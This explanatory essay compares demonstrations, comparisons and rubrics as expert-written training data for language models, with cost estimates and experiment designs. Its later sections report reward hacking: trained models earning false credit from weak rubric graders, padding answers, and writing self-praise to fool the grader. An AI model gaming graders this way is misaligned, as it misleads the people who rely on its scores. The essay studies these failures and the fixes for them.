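*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* also looks at why verdicts vary. Some physicians are stricter than others, but this explains only 2.4% of the variation. Answers meet some criteria more often than others, which explains 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depends on the particular case and on chance. Part of this remainder comes from real differences between answers that physicians agree about, although the paper treats all of it as disagreement. A rough calculation from the disagreement rate suggests that these differences account for more than a quarter of the remainder.

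Missing information had a clearer effect on disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous in a way that more information could resolve. They disagreed on 13.4% when only the medicine itself was uncertain, and on 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. The simple formula, which assumes that errors are independent and that "met" and "unmet" are equally likely, gives about 0.35 bits per verdict at 28.0% disagreement and 0.63 at 13.2%.

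Spending a few minutes adding a patient's age or current medication to a prompt could therefore be more useful than asking for a second opinion. This is a guess, because the two figures come from different conversations and nobody tested adding the details. Missing information also explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would probably help even less, since removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

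### Good criteria can still rank answers badly

For *PRBench*, Akyürek and colleagues had independent experts judge whether each rubric criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant. The experts endorsed 93.9% of the criteria. On 101 tasks, two experts applied the rubrics to answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two experts' verdicts agreed with each other at a macro F1 of 0.813, and GPT-4.1's verdicts agreed with the experts' at 0.802.

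These results show that the criteria are mostly sound and that different graders can apply them consistently. This is evidence of criterion validity, meaning that each criterion checks something true and relevant. Neither check tested ranking validity, which is whether experts would choose the answer with the higher total, because neither asked an expert to choose between two whole answers.

The lawyer's rubric for the indemnification clause shows how rubric scores can disagree with expert preferences. Suppose Answer C finds every weakness in the clause and proposes better wording, but concludes that the client is well protected and can sign. It loses the five points for the conclusion and scores 18 out of 23, or 0.78. Answer B, which gave the right advice but overlooked legal fees and offered no new wording, scored 0.74. Most lawyers would probably prefer B, because a client who follows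 C's advice will sign a bad contract. A reviewer could approve all six criteria without noticing that the conclusion carries too little weight.

Zheng and colleagues describe HealthBench's total score as compensatory, meaning that an answer can make up for failing one criterion with points from others. Their own benchmark uses a threshold that an answer passes only if it meets several conditions together. The lawyer could do something similar for contract reviews by capping the score of any answer that reaches the wrong conclusion. This rule would take a minute to write and would put B above C.

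Rubric totals can also be a poor guide to whether an answer is usable. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment banking tasks, the best model met slightly more than half the criteria, but bankers rated none of its outputs as ready for a client. One agent had to build a spreadsheet showing how a merger affects earnings, but it delivered fixed numbers that wouldn't change when a banker entered a new purchase price. The file scored 22 out of 100, though the researchers describe it as unusable. A low score can still correctly rank such a file below a better one, but training that rewards partial credit may improve many files without making any usable.

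The number of criteria for each step matters too. If the lawyer splits the point about the liability cap into three valid criteria with five points each, the cap counts three times as much. Experts differ over how far to divide the work. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), financial analysts chose whether they would rather grade with a generated rubric or an expert one. Two of them mostly rejected the generated rubric when it scored inputs and intermediate steps, while a third rejected it when it left out steps that the expert rubric scored.

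The *PRBench* reviewers disputed very few criteria, so an hour of reviewing a rubric line by line probably finds few problems. After a quick check for dangerous errors, a second expert might find more by comparing whole answers and looking for cases where the rubric scores don't match their preferences.

### Fitting rubrics to preferences

Expert preferences are also an imperfect standard, because experts disagree and no rubric can match them all. The three physicians who voted on each pair of answers in *ClinAlign* were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs, so on average two of them agreed about 70% of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts who compared research reports agreed on 71.4% of pairs.

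The study of research reports also used these choices to train a model that writes rubrics. On new pairs, the rubrics scored the experts' choice higher 65.7% of the time. The true upper limit is above the 71.4% that the paper treats as a practical upper bound, because a rubric that always followed the majority would match a single expert more often than two experts match each other. Still, the result suggests that the near-chance rankings in *JudgmentBench* aren't inevitable, and that comparisons can help produce better rubrics.

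Such accuracy figures can leave out ties and near-ties. *Rubricon* (2026) compares several ways of having models write rubrics and tests the rubrics' scores against human preferences on 1,147 tasks. It counts only pairs of answers whose scores differ by more than 0.10, which were between 46% and 62% of the comparisons, depending on the method. The rubrics barely separated the answers in the other pairs, so they would give a model in training only a weak signal on those pairs.

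A developer can test whether rubric scores agree with the lawyer's preferences by having the lawyer compare pairs of answers without seeing their scores. If the rubrics match the lawyer's choices 70% of the time, about 37 comparisons give an 80% chance of showing that the rubrics do better than a coin toss. At the median pace in *JudgmentBench*, that takes about 70 minutes, or as long as writing four rubrics for consultation notes. The pairs should come from a dozen or more tasks, because one good rubric is weak evidence that the others are good. The two answers in each pair should also be similar in length, or the scores may match the lawyer's choices only because longer answers do better on both.

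## Which data trains the better model for the same money

A rubric that ranks answers poorly might still train a good model, and a preference that most lawyers share might teach a model nothing new. Developers therefore can't use agreement among experts and graders to decide which format to buy. They could instead spend the same amount on each format and compare the trained models, but the largest set of budget experiments covers only demonstrations and comparisons.

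### A budget divided five ways

For *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra and colleagues did more than 1,000 training runs on small Llama and Qwen models (under 10 billion parameters). The four tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples per task. Demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the examples, and comparisons made up the rest. The researchers ran SFT on the demonstrations, then DPO on the comparisons.

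With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, it was better to include more comparisons, often three for every demonstration. On every task except instruction following, a model trained on 5,000 examples, 25% of them demonstrations, was about as good as one trained on 20,000 examples, 75% of them demonstrations.

Those two sets contain similar numbers of comparisons, 3,750 and 5,000. The larger one has 15,000 demonstrations and the smaller 1,250, but the extra demonstrations brought no clear benefit. On mathematics, though, even the best mix was only modestly better than demonstrations alone, and part of the apparent saving there may have appeared only because scores had stopped rising.

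A developer probably doesn't need to find the exact best mix. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, tried the same five splits on models of up to 14 billion parameters. On most tasks, 55% to 75% of the possible range of mixes scored within 10% of the best. That margin is generous, since a model that solves 72% of problems would count as near-optimal if the best one solved 80%. They excluded budgets under 5,000 examples from this analysis because the results were too noisy. The lawyer could make only about 3,100 comparisons in 100 hours, so their finding may not apply to a budget that small.

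### Why comparisons alone failed on mathematics

DPO alone barely improved the math scores of models fresh from pretraining, which Raghavendra and colleagues call the cold-start problem. One of their test questions asks for the price of boots that cost $5 more than two pairs of heels combined. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104.

| Training | What the model wrote |
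|---|---|
| None | "The boots cost $200", with no working |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Clear numbered steps, but it subtracted the $5 and got $94 |
| 10,000 comparisons | Some algebra, then the same line over and over, with no answer |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | Clear numbered steps and the right answer, $104 |

The researchers also checked 50 answers from each model by hand. Training on comparisons alone encouraged some step-by-step working, but the model didn't learn the required format and didn't get many more answers right.

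The likely cause is DPO's penalty for moving away from its reference copy. If that copy almost never produces step-by-step answers, the penalty makes them hard to learn. Lowering $\beta$, which weakens the penalty, raised mathematics scores slightly. Adding a few demonstrations works better because the model learns the format before DPO makes its copy. On mathematics, using demonstrations for just 10% of 10,000 examples largely solved the problem. On instruction following, where the starting model was already closer to the desired style, the gains were more gradual.

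The mathematics comparisons also depended on demonstrations, because a Llama model already trained on 1,000 worked solutions wrote the answers in each pair. A developer collecting such pairs would have had to pay for the demonstrations even for the run that officially used none.

A lawyer would usually start with a model that can already write a passable contract review, so a cold start is less likely. It could still happen if the firm wants an unusual format that the model never produces on its own.

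### When a demonstration costs seven times as much

A budget counted in examples is equivalent to a budget in money only if demonstrations and comparisons cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore recalculated the cost of their existing mathematics and instruction-following datasets, without any new training, for demonstrations that cost 10, 5, 2, 1 or 0.2 times as much as comparisons. At most of these ratios, it was better to buy some demonstrations first and spend more of the budget on comparisons. It was best to spend a larger share on demonstrations when the budget was small or when demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

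Their only evidence for human prices is an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per annotated example, from a paper about benchmarks, and one project's cost of $0.67 per comparison through Google Cloud. They conclude that a demonstration costs one to two times as much as a comparison, but dividing the two prices gives about 0.75 to 1.5. Neither price would cover a professional's work, since a lawyer paid $100 an hour earns a dollar every 36 seconds.

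The only costs measured in the study were GPT-4o's, at $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison. GPT-4o wrote the mathematics solutions and scored the answers in the pairs, and the instruction-following data was also synthetic. For helpfulness, a "demonstration" was the highest-rated of several existing answers, so nobody wrote one for the experiment. None of the four tasks needed a doctor, lawyer or scientist.

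The ratio can be much higher for professional work, roughly seven to one by the overall averages in *GDPval*. For illustration only, the table applies that ratio to the two datasets that performed equally well, using the price of one comparison as the unit of cost.

| Dataset | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Cost at 1:1 | Cost at 7:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples, 25% demonstrations | 1,250 | 3,750 | 5,000 | 12,500 |
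| 20,000 examples, 75% demonstrations | 15,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 110,000 |

The smaller set now costs about a ninth as much as the larger one, instead of a quarter. But demonstrations account for 70% of its cost and only 25% of its examples. A developer who spent 25% of the 12,500 units on demonstrations would get 446 of them and 9,375 comparisons. Demonstrations would then be under 5% of the examples, a share the five-way experiment didn't test.

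The calculation assumes that a seven-hour deliverable and an hour-long comparison would teach a model as much as the short examples in the experiment did, which nobody has checked. The scale is also far beyond the lawyer's budget, since even the smaller set would take 12,500 hours at an hour per comparison.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) matched budgets in dollars, but it compared human preference data with synthetic data, not one format with another. It assumed $1.30 per human comparison, well below what a professional would charge. The results still suggest that a small purchase can make a model worse. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time. After training on 230 human comparisons, worth about $300, they won only 20% of the time, and it took about 6,000 comparisons to regain the original win rate.

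Banerjee and colleagues used every comparison twice, first running SFT on the preferred answer and then DPO on the pair. The preferred answers in the lawyer's comparisons could also serve as demonstrations at no extra cost, if they are good enough to imitate.

### One set of expert answers, three uses

Researchers have tested comparisons against demonstrations under a common budget, but they have mostly tested rubrics against other kinds of automatic reward. In the main experiments of *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 prompts in medicine and another 20,000 in science. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, each guided by a reference answer to each question.

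The main baseline used the same grading model but told it only to rate each answer from 1 to 10, without a rubric. Compared with that baseline, rubrics raised the trained model's score by up to 31% on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. The advantage was small when the baseline grader could see a reference answer. Grading by four general criteria, such as conciseness and factual accuracy, worked less well than using rubrics written for each question.

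Their smaller HealthBench experiment comes closer to comparing formats. The table shows scores on the test prompts.

| Training signal | Experts' contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's rating, with no reference or rubric | none | 23.9% |
| Grader's rating against a reference answer | answers | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, with no reference answer | none | 32.0% |
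| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | answers | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | rubrics | 34.8% |

Three of these methods apparently used the same expert answers, so they used equal amounts of expert time, although the researchers didn't set out to equalize it. The answers helped least when the model imitated them, more when a grader used them as a reference, and most when they were the basis for a rubric. A developer who already has a few hundred of the lawyer's contract reviews could therefore try turning them into rubrics before paying for anything new.

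Physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics that o3-mini derived from expert answers. The 1.1-point difference is too small to matter, because another run with o3-mini's rubrics, apparently with the same setup, scored 37.2%. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers reached 34.2%, so it isn't clear how much the experts added.

Some rubric features may not be worth an expert's time. In tests by Gunjal and colleagues, the score was 37.2% with the full rubric, 38.8% without the labels showing each criterion's importance, and still 37.2% without the criteria about common mistakes. They suspect that a model writes weak criteria about mistakes because predicting mistakes takes expertise. If so, the lawyer might add more by listing likely mistakes than by adjusting the importance labels.

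The gap between SFT and rubrics is harder to interpret. The researchers report no hours for either the expert answers or the physicians' rubrics, so those two rows aren't matched on expert cost. The physicians' rubrics also determined the test scores, which favours a model trained to satisfy similar criteria, and the rubric-trained models used more computation. No model in the experiment trained on comparisons made by experts.

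Other experiments are more favourable to human rubric writers. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), human-written rubrics trained a better model than synthetic ones on seven of nine measures. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) cites an accuracy gap of about 27 points between human and model-written rubrics when the same grader applies both. The model-written medical rubrics may have done so well because the model had access to expert answers.

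### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, isolated the source of the verdict more carefully. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each of 130,000 user instructions. It read answers of varying quality, then listed the ways an answer could fail. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each instruction, and the larger model scored both on every item. Small programs helped score items that code can check, such as whether a keyword appears.

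The researchers then labelled the higher-scoring answer as better and ran DPO on the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. For the baselines, a ready-made reward model or a grader without a checklist chose the better answer instead. The DPO step was the same each time, so the results show how useful each way of choosing was. Another baseline was SFT on the larger model's own answers.

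| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| SFT on the larger model's answers | 66.9 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Grader without a checklist | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
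| Checklists | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first three tests measure how well a model follows explicit requirements, and the last two cover more general requests. Only checklists improved every score, but the Skywork reward model scored far higher than checklists on AlpacaEval and slightly higher on Arena-Hard. These results support checklists mainly for tasks with clear requirements. A contract review has many such requirements, but it also depends on overall judgment. Chen and colleagues claim too much when they cite this work in their survey as evidence that checklists consistently outperform reward models.

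The reward models were better at predicting which of two answers people prefer. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, which tests that ability, the Skywork reward model scored 98.1 and the checklists scored 88.5. Even so, training with checklists produced the better model on three of the five benchmarks.

Expert hours were not equal here either. No person wrote the checklists, and the study leaves out the cost of the data behind the reward models. The SFT baseline is also weak evidence about expert demonstrations, because another model wrote its demonstrations. Grading with the checklists took a lot of computing, about four days on eight high-end GPUs.

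Checklists written after looking at candidate answers led to a FollowBench score of 75.3, against 72.8 for checklists written from the instruction alone. This supports having the lawyer read some of the model's reviews before writing criteria. When Viswanathan and colleagues started with a model that had only been pretrained, SFT beat checklist training on FollowBench by 55.8 to 51.7. As in the mathematics experiment, a model that can't yet follow instructions well may need demonstrations first.

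### Rubric studies that leave out expert time

Later studies add evidence that rubric rewards work, but they don't show that rubrics are the best use of an expert's hour. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 to 3,000 items with model-written rubrics. That model outperformed models trained on much larger datasets with SFT and with other rewards. But it had already been through SFT, and the comparison doesn't include expert costs.

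In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine-learning specialists preferred the rubric-trained model's research plans to the original model's in 70% of their judgments, and the average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The test compared the rubric-trained model only with the original, so a different use of the same budget might have done equally well.

*RubiCap* (2026) reports the cost of data for training a model to describe images. Models wrote sample captions and rubrics for 50,000 images for about $628, or 1.3 cents per image, compared with $5 to $10 for a human caption. Almost all of the saving comes from having models write captions instead of people, and very little from choosing rubrics over demonstrations, because the model-written captions alone cost about a cent each.

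In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues had specialists grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria, which a model then applied throughout training. If each grade and explanation took six minutes, about the pace in *PERSONAJUDGE*, the specialists needed only about ten hours.

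The trained model was up to 6% better at finding answers in the top three search results than models trained with pass-or-fail rewards. The finer scores helped because attempts received different rewards in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward. But the new reward also included an automatic measure of search quality, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the experts' criteria. Bansal and colleagues didn't test what ten hours of demonstrations or comparisons would have achieved.

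### The missing equal-cost experiment

No published study appears to have compared models trained on all three formats at equal expert cost, or even on just expert-written rubrics and SFT. The 2021 experiment with book summaries came closest to such a test for demonstrations and comparisons, but it used contractors and had no rubrics. Yang and colleagues say that rubrics and preferences are rarely compared directly because there is little data on both from the same experts on the same tasks. Their data partly fills that gap, but only for evaluating answers.

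A useful experiment could start with one model and one large set of contract questions. The researchers would randomly assign lawyers to three groups, each with 100 hours to produce one format. The hours would include training, reading and review. The researchers would then train five models:

1. SFT on the demonstrations.
2. DPO on comparisons of the starting model's own answers.
3. Reinforcement learning with the lawyers' rubrics.
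4. Reinforcement learning with rubrics that a model derives from the demonstrations.
5. Reinforcement learning with rubrics that a model writes without expert help.

The fourth model needs no extra expert time and would test the most promising result from the HealthBench experiment. The fifth would show how much of the improvement comes from the lawyers. If the starting model can't produce the required format, comparisons and rubrics would be at a disadvantage, so all five models should first train on the same few demonstrations.

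The researchers would also need to count computing costs. Suppose each of 340 rubrics is used to score 16 answers in each of ten rounds of training, at one cent per answer. The grading would cost $544, compared with $10,000 for 100 hours of a lawyer's time at $100 an hour. Giving each of the other groups five more hours of expert time would roughly even out the costs.

Lawyers who produced none of the training data would then compare the models' reviews of new contracts without knowing which model wrote them. The reviews in each pair should be similar in length. Scoring the reviews only with a rubric would favour the models trained on rubrics. If one model's reviews win 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five models make ten pairings, so the test would need about 2,000 comparisons, or about 64 hours at the median pace in *JudgmentBench*.

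One unusually good or careless lawyer could distort the result, so three separate teams should produce each format. The experiment would then take 900 hours of training work and 64 of testing, and cost about $96,000. That is less than the roughly $154,000 experts earned for building the *LEXRUBRIC* benchmark. The researchers could also retrain each model on only the first 25 hours of work to show whether the best format for a pilot differs from the best one for a full project.

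## How well each kind of data carries over to new models and tasks

The lawyer's 100 hours cost about $10,000, and the developer may well replace the model trained on that work within a year. It will then want to reuse the demonstrations, comparisons or rubrics on the new model, and it may also want better reviews of leases, which the lawyer never looked at. Data that still helps with a new model may not help with a new task, and vice versa. The criterion about the three-month cap can be used with any model, but it doesn't apply to leases. Demonstrations that open with a verdict may teach a model to open every kind of review that way, but they add nothing once a newer model does so unprompted.

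### Expert answers age as models improve

For HealthBench, OpenAI had physicians write answers to the benchmark's conversations, some on their own and some starting from models' answers. The physicians improved on older models' answers but not on newer ones', so imitating the physicians' answers would do little for the newer models. The physicians may still have had plenty to teach, because newer models still fail many of the criteria that physicians wrote for the benchmark.

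In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) timed nine ophthalmologists as they answered 144 questions about cataract surgery in three ways: from scratch, by editing a draft from GPT-4o, and by telling GPT-4o what to change. Each question got one answer of each kind. Other ophthalmologists in the study rated the answers without knowing which method their colleagues had used. Answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters, compared with more than 330 for the other two kinds, and got lower ratings for accuracy, completeness and safety.

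When editing directly, the doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. A developer who trained on all 144 "physician-edited" answers would mostly be training on GPT-4o's text. The doctors spent an average of 28 seconds per draft, including the ones they left alone, which works out to about two minutes of expert time per changed draft. Writing an answer from scratch took 52 seconds.

Some of the corrections mattered. Doctors corrected a claim that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye during the operation, and advice to fast for six hours when two were enough. But an unchanged draft is weak evidence that the doctor agreed with it. One doctor left in advice to wait a week before washing the hair, although he would have said two, because the draft was "not completely wrong". Sharma and colleagues didn't collect ratings of the drafts before editing, so the study can't show how much the editing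 improved them.

Correct answers written by people can also be worse training data than answers written by a model. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), a Mistral model scored 44.0% on GSM8K after training on the dataset's reference solutions and 62.5% after training on GPT-4's solutions. On a programming test, however, the reference solutions did slightly better, at 37.0% against 34.7%.

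A corrected draft can also be paired with the original as a comparison, as in the stepwise rewrites by CH-Wang and colleagues. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) similarly treats edits to summaries of hospital stays as training data, but the edits were simulated, and nurse practitioners checked only a sample of them.

### Old comparisons and new answers

A reward model trained on old comparisons can score answers poorly once a newer model writes different ones. Suppose the better review in each old pair usually caught the liability cap and was usually longer. The reward model will then favour both features. If the newer model always catches the cap, length may be the main remaining difference that affects the score, and reinforcement learning will then produce longer reviews. This is an example of distribution shift, where the reward model scores answers that differ from those it was trained on.

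The same problem affects DPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) calls pairs on-policy if the model in training, or a recent version of it, generated the answers. *InCo-DPO* (2025) compared on-policy pairs with pairs from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst answers in both cases. The Qwen pairs worked better for a Mistral model with little post-training. The on-policy pairs worked better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already had more post-training.

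This test used mismatched data, not old data. A developer reusing last year's comparisons usually has answers from a weaker model, so it would have the mismatch without the benefit of better writing. The loss may be smaller on open-ended tasks. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that on-policy pairs help mostly where answers are objectively right or wrong, as in mathematics, and make little difference on tasks such as creative writing. A contract review has elements of both. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) adds that how much such pairs help a model changes during training.

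Even fresh comparisons go out of date during training, because reinforcement learning moves the model away from the answers that the lawyer judged. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2023, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, then optimized a language model to score well on the second one. The language model's gold score rose roughly with the square root of $K$, a measure of how far the model had moved from its starting point, and then fell.

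Their work left open how the turning point depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the true improvement $\Delta$ that $M$ comparisons can support:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among possible answers, and $p$ is the share of those answers that are candidates for a given question. When $p is higher, comparisons made for one question are more useful for others. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the model further can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

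Because of the logarithm, extra comparisons of the same kind add little. Doubling the lawyer's 3,100 comparisons raises the limit by only 4% if $p$ is 1, and by 8% if $p$ is 0.01. Aouad and colleagues tested the shape of this law with up to 300,000 comparisons of one model's answers, all labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The theory assumes that the comparisons provide no information about answers outside the dataset. Real reward models do generalize to similar answers, but the assumption is fairly accurate when a new model writes something quite different.

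A developer can have people judge the new model's answers and retrain the reward model on those judgments, as Meta did every week for Llama 2. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that repeated updates slow over-optimization but bring smaller gains each time. The survey also describes reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring, which did better on validation tasks, but this advantage shrank and often reversed once training began. High accuracy on older comparisons therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model is safe to train against.

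### Criteria that every answer meets

A rubric describes the task rather than particular answers, so it can remain useful for models released after it was written. In the newer version of *Health-SCORE*, Yang and colleagues added criteria from their list of 29 to the prompt of GPT-5, which OpenAI released after physicians had written the HealthBench rubrics on which the list is based. On health data tasks, GPT-5's score for awareness of context rose from 0.23 to 0.50, and its score for accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.69. The gains were nearly the same when a second model did the grading.

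But a criterion stops providing a training signal once every answer meets it. If a model meets a criterion 99% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 attempts will contain no failure, so the criterion won't distinguish between the attempts in those groups. A rubric is saturated when this happens to nearly all its criteria. Shah and colleagues' consultation notes had reached this point when at least a quarter of them scored 100%.

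Benchmark builders guard against saturation by discarding easy tasks. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) keeps a clinical task only if three leading models average below 0.60 on its rubric. Its five tasks average between 0.09 and 0.57. Developers still benefit from keeping saturated rubrics, which are an easy way to check that later training hasn't made the model worse at tasks it could already do.

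### Learning to satisfy the wording

A rubric can also fail while scores on it are still rising. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong model as the grader. Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit as met. They counted a credit as false if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it. The table gives false credits as a share of new credits, weighted by points.

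| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

These figures are probably too low, because all three judges had to reject a credit before it counted as false. The damage also showed on HealthBench, which the researchers hadn't used for training. The score there peaked at step 200 with the weak grader and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas it kept rising to the end with the strong grader. Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader in much the same way.

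The largest group of false credits, 33%, came from criteria with several parts. The lawyer's criterion "Points out that legal fees and settlements fall on the client" has two parts, and a grader may accept a review that mentions only the fees. The lawyer could split it into two criteria and divide its four points between them in a minute. Another 21% of false credits went to text that was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but the different kinds of mistakes occurred in almost the same proportions.

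Even with the strong grader, the result of the medical run depended on whether the judges used the rubrics. With the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without them, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The judges were also models, so a panel of physicians might have disagreed with them.

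The rubrics probably caused part of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% went to checks for errors or unwanted content. HealthBench's physicians gave 22.5% to such checks, which suggests that experts can help most by specifying what an answer must avoid. The *Health-SCORE* list includes a criterion against verbosity and unnecessary detail, and after training with it, a model's answers averaged 364 tokens, down from 683. Yang and colleagues point out that short answers can still exploit a rubric, for example with stock phrases.

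### Updating criteria during training

Nobody can list every future mistake in advance. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes earlier work in which models learned to praise themselves with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often fooled the grader. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues therefore add criteria while training runs:

1. For each prompt, the model in training writes eight answers. An earlier version of the model writes eight more.
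2. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and lists differences that the current rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns the useful differences into weighted criteria and removes duplicates, which leaves about eight.
4. The grader scores the new answers with the original rubric and the added criteria together.

They tested the method on 1,864 scientific and mathematical prompts with rubrics written by experts. On held-out prompts, graded with experts' rubrics only, the starting model scored 33.6. Training with fixed expert rubrics raised the score to 39.2. Adding new criteria written from pairs of answers raised it to as much as 41.5, and writing them from single answers gave 40.9. Comparing answers therefore helps somewhat to find what a rubric lacks, but on these prompts most of the gain over fixed rubrics came from adding criteria, whether or not answers were compared.

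No expert took part in the updates, and one couldn't have kept up. Three passes over 1,864 prompts with eight pairs each make about 45,000 comparisons, which would take 1,400 hours at the lawyers' median pace in *JudgmentBench*. A lawyer could realistically compare a few dozen pairs between training runs and add criteria for whatever the rubrics had missed. *MetaRubric* (2026) also revises criteria in response to the model's errors, but requires the changes to preserve what the original rubric was meant to check. A limit like this seems wise, because a model that can rewrite the lawyer's criteria could gradually remove the lawyer's judgment from them.

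Other fixes keep the criteria but change how the developer uses them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies models that make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones, and considers grouping criteria so that an answer earns points only if it meets every criterion in the group. The lawyer could group the conclusion with the point about the cap, so that a review with the wrong conclusion earns neither. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses programs to check whatever they can and shows the grader only the evidence it needs for each criterion. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, early training runs made research plans much longer, so the researchers set a strict length limit for the plan but let the model reason at any length beforehand.

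A developer can also stop training in time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger grader from another model family score the answers every 20 steps, to see whether the training grader has become too generous. The study of false credits found a signal that needs no second grader. The model writes answers $o$ to a question $x$ with the rubric $C$ in view, and the researchers calculate how much less likely it would have been to write them without it:

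$$\text{gap} = \text{average of}\ \big[\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)\big]\ \text{per token}$$

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to write such answers unaided. With the weak grader, the gap stopped closing at about the time real quality peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

### Tasks the expert never saw

To test transfer, the researchers also evaluated the models trained with the same scientific rubrics on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

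| Training | Held-out expert prompts | GPQA-Diamond | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6 | 34.7% | 79.2% |
| Fixed expert rubrics | 39.2 | 36.2% | 79.9% |
| Rubrics updated during training | 41.5 | 38.1% | 80.5% |

Fixed rubrics raised scores by 5.6 points on prompts like those in training but by only 1.5 points on GPQA-Diamond. That test has 198 questions, so the 1.5-point gain is about three more correct answers and could easily be chance.

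The researchers also trained another copy on everyday requests with human-written rubrics. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat test, rose from 30.0% to 46.4%, but after a correction for answer length it went from 28.2% to 28.0%. Updated rubrics raised the corrected rate modestly, to between 30.4% and 31.5%. Longer answers may sometimes be better, but most of what transferred seems to have been a tendency to write more.

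The medical evidence is more encouraging. Besides doing well on CSEDB, the *Health-SCORE* models made substantial gains on HealthBench-Hard, especially at 32 billion parameters. The list's rule against inventing clinical facts, for example, applies to almost any patient. When asked to reformat a note about a child's ear infection, one untrained model added examination findings that nobody had reported, while the trained version kept to the facts. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* also reports significant gains across scientific fields, but models judged those gains using rubrics that other models had extracted from papers.

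Evidence about demonstrations is less direct. A model trained on LIMA's general examples did much worse at school mathematics than one trained on worked solutions, and in the checklist study, training a model to imitate a larger model's everyday answers lowered most of its test scores. Neither experiment used experts' demonstrations or tested a move between professional fields. Format seems to carry over more easily than skill, based on LIMA's 30 added dialogues.

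### Expert minutes for a refresh

The work an expert must do for a new model depends on the format of the data. The figures below come from different professions and tasks, so they give only a rough idea of the cost.

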